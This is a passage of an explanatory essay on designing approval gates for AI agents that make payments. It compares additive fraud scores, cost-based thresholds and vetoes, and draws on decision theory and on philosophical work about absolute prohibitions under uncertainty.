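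In 1933, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that the best test between two such hypotheses compares the likelihood ratio of all the evidence with a threshold. No other test with the same or a lower rate of false alarms detects more. If the signs are conditionally independent, meaning that they are unrelated among fraudulent requests and also among honest ones, the combined ratio is the product of the separate ratios. Its logarithm is therefore their sum:

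log Λ = log Λ₁ + log Λ₂ + log Λ₃.

A request with a new account and an urgent deadline, but no foreign account, scores 1.79 + 0.92 − 0.41 = 2.30, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 10. The next table compares four rules.

| Rule | Fraudulent requests stopped | Honest requests wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at −1 points or more (any sign) | 88% | 35.2% |
| Stop at 0.9 points or more (any two signs, or a new account alone) | 68% | 11.8% |
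| Stop at 1 point or more (any two signs) | 50% | 4.6% |
| Stop every foreign account and ignore the other signs | 40% | 10% |

The veto on foreign accounts is worse than the two-sign rule in both columns. The rule that any sign stops the request is a conjunction, and in this example it is also an additive test with a very low threshold. It is optimal for a company that will accept 35.2% false refusals, but most companies would prefer one of the other thresholds. With graded signs, separate ceilings usually aren't optimal at any setting, because they let through requests with several moderate signs that together make fraud likely.

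The best threshold depends on the costs. If a share π of requests is fraudulent, a fraud costs L and a false refusal costs C, the company minimises its expected cost by stopping a request when

Λ ≥ (1 − π)C / (πL).

If one request in 1,000 is fraudulent, a fraud loses $20,000 and a false refusal costs $80, the threshold is about 4. All requests with at least two signs exceed it, and no others do. For a $2,000 payment the threshold is about 40, so only requests with all three signs should be stopped. Nomotic's *Three-Tier Evaluation*, part of the documentation for a system that governs agents, describes a similar optional feature, which uses signal detection theory, the study of decisions from noisy evidence, to set thresholds according to the costs of errors.

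However, the signs may not be independent, because honest suppliers that move abroad have both a new account and a foreign one. If the signs were independent, 1% of honest requests would have both, and the pair's likelihood ratio would be 24. If the true share is 5%, the ratio is only 4.8, and adding the points for each sign separately overstates the evidence. The company should then score the pair together. It should also base the points on data rather than on a committee's opinion of each sign's importance, and update them when fraudsters change their methods.

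### Several hazards

Evidence about fraud can be added into one score, but criteria unrelated to fraud do not belong in it. If 95% of fraudulent requests and 95% of honest ones are within budget, the likelihood ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so being within budget does not change a request's fraud score. If another criterion, such as the agent's authority, does make fraud less likely, it should be included with the weight that the data support.

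For an example with two hazards, suppose a $20,000 payment has a 30% chance of going to a fraudster and a separate 1% chance of duplicating an earlier payment. If either error would lose the full amount, and the small chance of both is ignored, the expected loss is

0.30 × $20,000 + 0.01 × $20,000 = $6,200.

Ruling out a duplicate reduces this to $6,000, but it can't reduce the loss from fraud. Three more hazards of 1% each would make the payment more dangerous, but they would lower the average probability from 15.5% to 6.8%.

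Adding expected losses is therefore reasonable even when averaging risk scores is not. A company that limits total expected loss to $1,000 would stop this payment because of the fraud risk alone, and would also stop a payment whose many smaller risks together exceeded the limit.

If the company wants a veto on each hazard instead, it can add up the signs of each hazard separately and block the action if any total exceeds its limit. This is a class-level veto on criteria, where each class contains the signs of one hazard. A confirmed bank account can then offset an urgent deadline in the fraud total, but it can't offset signs of a duplicate payment.

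### The objection from expected utility

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, weighs the value of each outcome by its probability. Its continuity axiom requires that if outcome A is better than B, and B is better than C, a rational person would be indifferent between B and some gamble on A or C. *Continuity and catastrophic risk* explains that, as a result, no outcome is so bad that one should refuse to risk it for a high enough chance of a slight improvement.

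Suppose A is paying a supplier today and saving $100, B is paying next week without the saving, and C is losing $20,000 to a fraudster. If only the expected amount of money matters, the company should be indifferent between B and a gamble on A or C when the chance of C is about 0.5%. Under a strict veto on any risk of fraud, the company must choose B whenever that chance is above zero. This violates continuity, because no benefit could be large enough to justify even the smallest risk of fraud.

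Many people think that some catastrophes are not worth risking for a small gain, but this intuition is hard to confine to extreme cases. *Continuity and catastrophic risk* argues that even a weakened form of continuity, "continuity for easy cases", conflicts with this intuition if preferences are transitive and a weak principle about trade-offs holds. The paper then considers a still weaker condition that is compatible with the intuition. A defender of strict vetoes could adopt that condition, but would have to give up more of the standard theory.

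A ceiling is less extreme because it accepts small risks, but it treats nearly equal risks very differently. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney asks why an act with a 27% chance of breaking a promise should be entirely acceptable while one with a 28% chance is forbidden.

Any rule that returns yes or no has such a boundary, including a weighted average with a refusal threshold. If the company refuses a payment when its expected loss exceeds its benefit, the two are almost equal near the boundary, so a mistake there costs little. A mistake near a ceiling can cost much more. Suppose the ceiling on the chance of fraud is 5% and a $20,000 payment would bring a benefit of $5,000. At a 5.1% chance of fraud, the ceiling forbids the payment even though the expected loss is only $1,020. Referring cases near or above the ceiling to a person who can weigh the benefit would reduce this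 cost.

### Absolute prohibitions under uncertainty

Moral philosophers have studied the same problem for absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on killing innocent people whatever the consequences. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers three ways to apply such a prohibition when nobody knows whether an act would violate it.

- **Forbid any risk.** This would rule out almost everything, because nearly every act has some chance of violating the prohibition.
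- **Forbid only certain violations.** The prohibition would then almost never apply, because hardly anything is certain.
- **Forbid risks above a threshold.** Two acts may then each be permissible although doing both is not.

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, illustrate the last problem with two skiers, each about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save each group is to shoot the skier responsible. Suppose shooting a deliberate killer is permissible but shooting someone who is unaware of the danger is absolutely forbidden, and an act is ruled out if its chance of breaking this prohibition exceeds 10%. If each skier has an independent 8% chance of being unaware, each shot is permissible on its own. But the chance that at least one is unaware is 1 − 0.92², or about 15.4%, so shooting both is forbidden.

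One reply is to judge each shot separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* challenges this with a variation in which a single bullet can hit both skiers. It seems odd to permit firing two bullets but forbid firing one. A payment system has the same problem if it accepts two risky payments separately but refuses them as a batch.

*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) proposes a separate threshold for each person whose rights are at risk. Under this rule, it is permissible to shoot both skiers, because neither faces more than an 8% risk of being wronged. For payments, this would mean one threshold per supplier instead of one for the whole batch.

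Huemer objects that this rule can favour the worse act. With a threshold of 10%, it forbids an attack with a 10.1% chance of killing one innocent person. Yet it can permit destroying one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million innocent people, because no individual faces more than a 10% risk. A company that sets a ceiling for each supplier should therefore also limit the total expected loss.

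Another reply is to apply the threshold to the whole series of acts. Huemer's counterexample is that even a very cautious criminal court system will eventually punish someone innocent if it tries enough people. An agent would have the same problem. If each payment has an independent 0.01% chance of going to the wrong account and the total chance of any error may not exceed 10%, the agent has to stop permanently after 1,053 payments. A limit on losses over a fixed period avoids this, but it is no longer an absolute prohibition.

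A more promising reply limits how much the benefits can count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this approach to Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological absolutism and risk*, among others. For example, the value of saving lives might approach but never exceed 100, however many are saved, while killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. Saving any number of lives then can't justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, but saving enough lives can justify an act with a risk below 10% of doing so.

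This gives a ceiling that is not arbitrary, because it follows from two values the company can discuss. It also allows smaller risks for smaller benefits. The main drawback is extreme caution near the upper limit, because once the benefits are close to 100, even large further benefits count for almost nothing.

Tarsney derives a threshold without assigning such values. Suppose someone wants to go to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. If the promise is at least 50% likely, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of moral value, from avoiding a broken promise to keeping a real one. Below 50%, the game is more likely to lead to an outcome at least as good as watching it without having made a promise, so painting is no longer clearly superior. This threshold is principled but too lenient for payments, since few companies would accept a 40%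 chance that an account belongs to a fraudster.

Huemer prefers to abandon absolute priority. If a violation that is sure to happen has a large but finite weight W, a violation with probability p has weight p × W. A serious harm can then outweigh almost any ordinary benefit, but a tiny risk of that harm doesn't always decide the matter.

### When a veto expresses authority

These objections assume that a veto is a judgement of how bad an outcome is, but defenders can answer that some vetoes are not. In *Right-to-Act*, the required conditions determine whether an action is legitimate, not how it scores. Besanson similarly distinguishes satisfying constraints from combining preferences, and objects to weighted sums only where a control is supposed to be able to block an action on its own.

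Suppose an agent that may approve payments of up to $5,000 proposes one of $20,000 that would save the company a great deal of money. The saving does not give the agent authority to approve the payment, but the finance director may weigh the saving against the risk and approve it. The veto therefore determines who makes the trade-off. It does not imply that exceeding the limit would be infinitely bad, and it need not violate continuity, because the company as a whole still treats the benefit as relevant.

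Legal requirements and other people's rights work in much the same way. Profit does not entitle a company to disclose an employee's salary unlawfully, and the employee's consent matters more than the size of the profit. An expected utility calculation can also leave out this kind of wrong. If an agent makes an unauthorised payment and the money happens to reach the right account, the loss is zero, but the agent still lacked authority.

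This defence does not cover every veto. A ceiling on the estimated chance of fraud is a judgement about harm, even if the company calls it a matter of authority, so the objections from expected utility apply to it in full. A veto based on authority is also a stronger reason to refer the action to someone with the right to approve it than to refuse it outright, unless nobody has that right.

A company may also be unsure whether a payment is authorised, because an email that appears to come from the finance director may be forged. The company still has to decide how much evidence is enough, but it can usually telephone the director before paying, an option that Smith and Jackson exclude from their example. When checking is quick and waiting does little harm, holding the action until someone confirms the fact is better than any numerical threshold. In an emergency, when there is no time to check,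 the company again has to decide whether the evidence it already has is enough.

### Screening first and weighing afterwards

A company can first veto options that fail a required condition, then use a score to rank the rest on everything else. Lonkar and Besanson both recommend this order. For example, an agent choosing a supplier might first exclude any whose bank account nobody has confirmed, and then compare the rest on price, delivery time and reliability. If the best remaining option may still be too poor, the score needs its own refusal threshold.

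Ahn proposes a two-stage review for deciding whether to deploy an AI system. The first stage rejects uses with an unacceptable feature, such as a serious infringement of fundamental rights, a legal prohibition or no independent way to correct an error. The people in charge must define these features in advance and may not mark a requirement as satisfied when the data are insufficient. The second stage compares the remaining options on matters such as performance, accessibility and operating cost. This comparison may use a weighted sum, but reviewers must record their reasons and any dissent separately.

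Ahn describes a gate that can allow, hold or deny a single action. The gate holds or denies an external transfer that lacks its second approval. An unknown result must never silently become permission for an irreversible, high-risk action.

Nomotic's *Weights and Vetoes* uses one score for both stages. It rates each action on 14 dimensions. Eight of them, including authority, scope and ethical alignment, have a veto. The scores measure safety, so 1 is best. If a dimension with a veto scores zero, the overall score becomes zero and the system denies the action. If the only veto comes from the human override dimension, the system sends the action to a person instead of denying it.

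If there is no veto, the system calculates a weighted average in which each dimension's weight is multiplied by its confidence. The agent's record can then move the result up or down by 10%. If the lowest score is below 0.2, the system also subtracts

0.3 × (0.2 − lowest score).

By default, it allows an action at 0.7 or more, denies it at 0.3 or less and examines it further in between.

The subtraction is meant to keep the average from masking one very bad score, but it is never more than 0.06. Suppose payee verification belongs to a dimension without a veto, and that dimension scores 0 while the other 13 score 1. With equal weights and full confidence, the average is 0.929 and the result after subtraction is 0.869. The payment goes ahead even if the agent has the worst possible record, whereas a veto on payee verification would stop it.

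Weighting scores by confidence can make the problem worse. If the system has only 0.1 confidence in the zero for payee verification and full confidence in the other scores, the average rises to 0.992. This makes the payment look safer, even though weak evidence of a problem is a reason to check the account when payee verification is a separate condition. Discounting a weakly supported warning makes sense when it is one of several signs of the same hazard.

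In both schemes, good scores cannot override a veto, but the schemes treat doubtful cases differently. Ahn requires a hold when a critical fact is unknown. Nomotic's standard settings allow an action with a middling score if the agent has a moderate record and every heavily weighted dimension scores at least 0.4. An optional setting refers a case to a person when the expected value of the information exceeds the cost of review. Otherwise, it allows low-scoring actions only if a wrong approval would do little harm.

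In Nomotic, a wrongful denial also affects later decisions. Each denial lowers the agent's trust score by 0.05, while each approved and completed action raises it by 0.015. An agent therefore needs four successful actions to recover fully from one wrongful denial, and until then its actions are more likely to go to review.

These comparisons cover only the designs. Ahn has not built or tested the proposed system, and Nomotic's two documents give typical processing times but no rates of false refusals or missed harms.

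### Which criteria should have a veto?

The company should first separate conditions that an action must meet from signs that something may be wrong. If a criterion matters only as evidence of fraud, the company should combine it with the other evidence of fraud. A criterion is a better candidate for a veto if failing it is enough to make the action impermissible, nothing else can remedy the failure, and a reliable check exists. Ahn adds that each prohibition should have a named, legitimate authority behind it and depend on an observable event, not on the agent's assessment of itself.

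For a condition based on harm, the company can estimate whether a gate is worth its cost. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a proposed gate would stop 20% of all frauds, none of which the other gates catch. If an average fraud costs $20,000, the gate saves $4 per payment. If it also wrongly stops 2% of sound payments at a cost of $80 each, it costs about $1.60 per payment and is worth having. If an average fraud costs only $2,000, the gate saves $0.40 per payment and is not worth having. This calculation does not apply to a legal requirement, although it may help the company choose a cheaper way to check compliance.

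The same criterion can warrant a veto in one process and not in another. Lonkar's example is a date, which matters only moderately in a search index but may be critical when it determines a legal deadline. The company should therefore decide whether a criterion gets a veto based on how it will use the information, and should do so before it has the test results.

Nomotic recommends agreeing on vetoes before weights, because people find it easier to agree on what would be catastrophic than on the relative importance of lesser concerns. But agreeing on vetoes first can also produce too many of them. Security, legal and finance departments may each accept the others' vetoes in return for their own, without having to count the false refusals that all the vetoes together would cause. Nomotic also recommends using realistic examples, which would help if they included sound actions that the proposed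 vetoes would stop. The review it suggests holding every 90 days could then compare how often people overturned each veto.

The people who choose the vetoes often don't suffer the consequences of their choice. A security manager may be blamed for a fraud but not for 183 late payments, and so has a reason to add gates, although the late payments harm the suppliers. A sales manager may have a reason to remove gates, although customers suffer most of the harm if an agent sends their data to the wrong person.

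The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Under this principle, a supplier could reasonably accept occasional delays from a check that also protects its own payments from theft, but it has less reason to accept them from a check that serves only the buyer.

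Ahn's policy record lists the interest each prohibition protects, who can approve an exception and how to appeal. The company may also learn of false refusals through appeals, because a supplier whose payment is late notices the problem before the accounts department does.
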